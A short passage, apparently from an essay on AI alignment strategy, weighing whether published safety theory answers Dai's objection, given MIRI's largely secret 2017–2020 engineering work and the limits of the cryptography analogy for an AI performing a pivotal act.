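Published theory could answer part of Dai's objection, because outsiders can check a theorem but not a private feeling that an AI is safe. MIRI's engineering programme of 2017 to 2020 was mostly secret, so it could not have allowed such checks. But the cryptographers had also published their proofs, and the designers of an AI performing a pivotal act would understand its working conditions much less well than a cryptographer understands a cipher.
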